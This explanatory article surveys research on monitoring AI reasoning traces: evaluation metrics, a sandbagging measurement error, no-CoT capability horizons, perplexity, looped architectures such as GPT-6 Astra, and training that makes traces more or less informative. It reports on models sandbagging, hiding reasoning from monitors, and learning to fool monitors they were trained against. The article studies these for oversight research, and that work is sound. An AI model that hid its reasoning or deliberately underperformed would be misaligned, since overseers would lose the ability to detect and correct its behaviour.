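The paper *Monitoring Monitorability* and its summary, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describe 13 evaluations of three kinds:

| Kind | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the task, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change affected the model's behaviour |
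| Process | Choose a problem that has only a few possible solutions, which experts list | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Choose a task where they can check some property of the output, such as cheating on a coding test | Whether the output has that property |

The main score is called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it,

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

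Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which a model uses a hint, and 10 of 100 runs in which the model does not. The score is sensitivity times specificity, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

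Intervention tests need a correction because a model would sometimes have given the hinted answer without the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags by the smallest share that the hint must have caused, and caps the score at 1. For example, if a hint raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 50% of runs, it must have caused at least 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 45% of the hinted answers would then score 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

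This correction fails when the hint has almost no effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes how this misled OpenAI in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Late in a training run, the model mostly stopped sandbagging. This made monitorability seem to fall, because the monitor was marked down for missing sandbagging that had not happened. OpenAI had run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every problem where the target behaviour was more frequent with the intervention. If an intervention has no effect, about half of the problems will pass that filter by chance.

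Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is large enough to count and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. With this change, too few problems qualified after about step 600 of the training run for OpenAI to report a score.

They also explain why OpenAI measures monitorability rather than faithfulness. A model that does a long multiplication without writing "2 × 2 = 4" has left out part of its computation, but a monitor that knows that product can still follow. Conversely, a trace can contain the relevant information in a form the monitor can't read. A monitorability score therefore depends on both the model and its monitor.

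### Longer traces reveal more

In the 2025 study, OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they wrote longer traces. Monitors that read the trace also did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final output. One exception was Scruples, which tests whether reasoning about pleasing the user shows up in the trace. Monitorability on that test was very low.

OpenAI compared its own models with three from other developers that show their full reasoning traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It concluded that most frontier reasoning models are fairly monitorable. This is some evidence that the result is not specific to OpenAI's training. But the comparison includes only one model from each of the other developers, so it can't separate the effect of model family from the effects of size or training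 method.

The experiments on OpenAI's own models were better controlled. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same problems. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to a larger model's accuracy and be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this longer reasoning takes a "monitorability tax". The exact size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model was clearly off the trend.

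Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, also helped the monitor. The new trace was more informative than the model's reply. Similarly, in the hint tests, acknowledgements were more common in traces than in answers.

### What a model can do without writing

A monitor that reads traces can't catch reasoning that a model doesn't need to write down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore studied no-CoT capability, which is how well a model solves problems when it isn't allowed to write a trace. The study found that better next-token prediction in the base model and some changes to the architecture raise this capability. Its other proxy for monitorability was how well a model can control what it writes in its trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can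 increase this control. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

On the first proxy, a low no-CoT score does not guarantee that a monitor will succeed, because a model may need its trace and still not reveal what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this kind.

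For a figure that covers several years, the best source is outside OpenAI. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning. They then estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time. The method fits a curve of the form

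P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls. With h = 3 minutes and b = 1, for example, the model would solve 20% of tasks that take a person 12 minutes.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Measured another way, it could solve half of the problems for which an older reasoning model, o3-mini, needed a trace of at least 1,500 tokens. The horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of the human times, and some of the questions test recall more than reasoning. On the other hand, forcing a reasoning model to answer immediately may make it perform below its ability.

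### Perplexity as a warning sign

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

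draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with the no-CoT capability of the models later trained from it. The post, on the forum LessWrong, concludes that progress in pretraining makes models harder to monitor, and that architectural changes can add to the effect. This agrees with the study by OpenAI and partly draws on it, so the two are not independent. A correlation across successive models also can't show how much of the gain comes from better prediction itself, since newer models usually differ in other ways too.

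If the link is causal, findings about traces are less likely to last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a Don't Worry About the Vase blog post about figures that OpenAI released in November, reports that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Most of the progress in the earlier period came from training models to reason in writing, which gave monitors more to read. The newer improvements may give them less.

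However, perplexity is hard to compare across families. Suppose two models give the number 347 a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model with a single token for 347 has a perplexity of 1,000 on it, while a model that writes three digits, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a perplexity of 10, even though both predict the number equally well. Differences in training data also make comparison harder, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that even OpenAI's series may not correct for a change of tokenizer. A perplexity threshold at which OpenAI's models become hard to monitor would therefore mean little for Claude or Gemini.

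### Depth, loops and GPT-6 Astra

The serial argument for why long calculations need a trace implies that the most important architectural changes are those that let a model do more steps in a row before it writes the next token. Adding layers is the obvious way to do this. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a rough estimate from open-weight models, in which the no-CoT horizon doubled for every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. These comparisons had several confounders, according to the post.

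If the estimate is right, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, because it amounts to about 2.6 successive increases of 1.3 times, each of which doubles the horizon. Running the same layers twice adds as many steps but no new weights, so it would presumably help less. It might still help with questions that need several facts, because the model can use a fact recalled late in the first pass to look up another in the second.

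In the system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than earlier models on its standard tests, meaning that Astra's traces contained less evidence of its misbehaviour. But on some tests monitors did almost as well as before, and monitors that saw only the model's actions did not get worse. Astra also writes shorter traces, which probably explains part of the drop. OpenAI added that if monitorability fell at a similar rate in later models, it would soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

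The system card also contains a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon in mathematics at about 30 minutes. This is ten times Ward, Gould and Woodruff's figure for GPT-5.5, but they used a much broader set of tasks, and AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The chart covered only OpenAI's models. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable are getting weaker, based on AISI's tests of models before release.

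It is disputed whether Astra's architecture contributed to the drop in monitorability. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the news outlet The Information cited an anonymous source in reporting that Astra is a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI attributes the drop to greater intelligence, not to the architecture or to any training pressure on the traces.

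The machine-learning researcher Raschka also thinks looping is a tiny change that need not hide any reasoning. The rough figure for layers suggests that a factor of two is not obviously harmless. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the actual factor, or how much a loop adds at this scale.

The number of loops may also be easier to change than the number of layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that OpenAI might have set the loop count low for now and could raise it later. Huginn, an older looped model, can run for 64 loops although its training rarely used that many. If Astra could also run for more loops than it usually did in training, a measurement of its traces could go out of date without any new pretraining. However, the largest published looped model uses only two loops, so adding more may not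 be worth the extra compute.

### When training changes what the trace reveals

Training can also make a trace less informative without changing the network's design. For example, if training penalises a model for writing about shortcuts, the model may take fewer of them or may just stop mentioning them. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in traces would not show which had happened.

OpenAI accidentally let the reward depend on the trace's content during some of the reinforcement learning for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI still expects monitorability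 to fall if training puts enough pressure on traces, and it aims not to grade them.

Training can also push a model towards more informative traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for the mutual information between its trace and its output, which is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about what the model will write next. If an observer would give the eventual answer a 50% chance after reading only the question and 90% after also reading the trace, the trace has supplied log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits about that answer. Mutual information is the average of this quantity over many traces and outputs. The method needs no labels, and because it uses no monitor, the model can't learn to fool a particular one.

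The researchers first tried the extra training on three models whose traces had deliberately been made harder to monitor. One had been trained to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the extra training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the trace more relevant to the final answer.

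However, a trace can predict an answer without revealing its cause. In the running example, a monitor that reads "17 × 6 = 112, 112 + 5 = 117" can predict the model's exact answer, but can't tell that the teacher's hint led to it. There is no obvious reason why a trace that also mentioned the teacher would earn a higher reward. This kind of training may therefore do more to help detect harmful outputs than to explain them.

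### How long a finding lasts, and who can check it

In December 2025, OpenAI examined two large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose early and then hardly changed. It cautioned that much more training might have a different effect. Nine months later its newest model, Astra, was less monitorable. The earlier result was not necessarily wrong, because it covered only those two runs and Astra differed from the earlier models in several ways at once.

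A finding that GPT models are fairly monitorable can't be assumed to hold for the next release. A study of traces needs to name the exact model and its reasoning setting, and someone has to repeat it after any change to pretraining, depth or the rewards used in training. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding on such changes, which assumes that developers will measure it each time.

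OpenAI has promised to report the scores in its system cards, and Guan and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code. Other researchers can run these tests on open-weight models, such as Nanbeige 4.2, which Raschka describes as the first notable open-weight model to use looping. The tests are harder to repeat on Astra or Gemini because users see at most a summary of the trace. OpenAI argues in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) that exact traces need protection because rivals could use them to copy a model's abilities. OpenAI also does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so outsiders can only approximate AISI's test.

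Without the weights, outsiders can't count Astra's loops, look for 102 in its activations or change a value there to see whether the answer changes accordingly. They also can't check whether training rewarded or penalised what the traces contained, and had to rely on OpenAI to report its own accident. European regulators may learn somewhat more, because Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, developers file the requested monitorability reports with the EU's AI Office.
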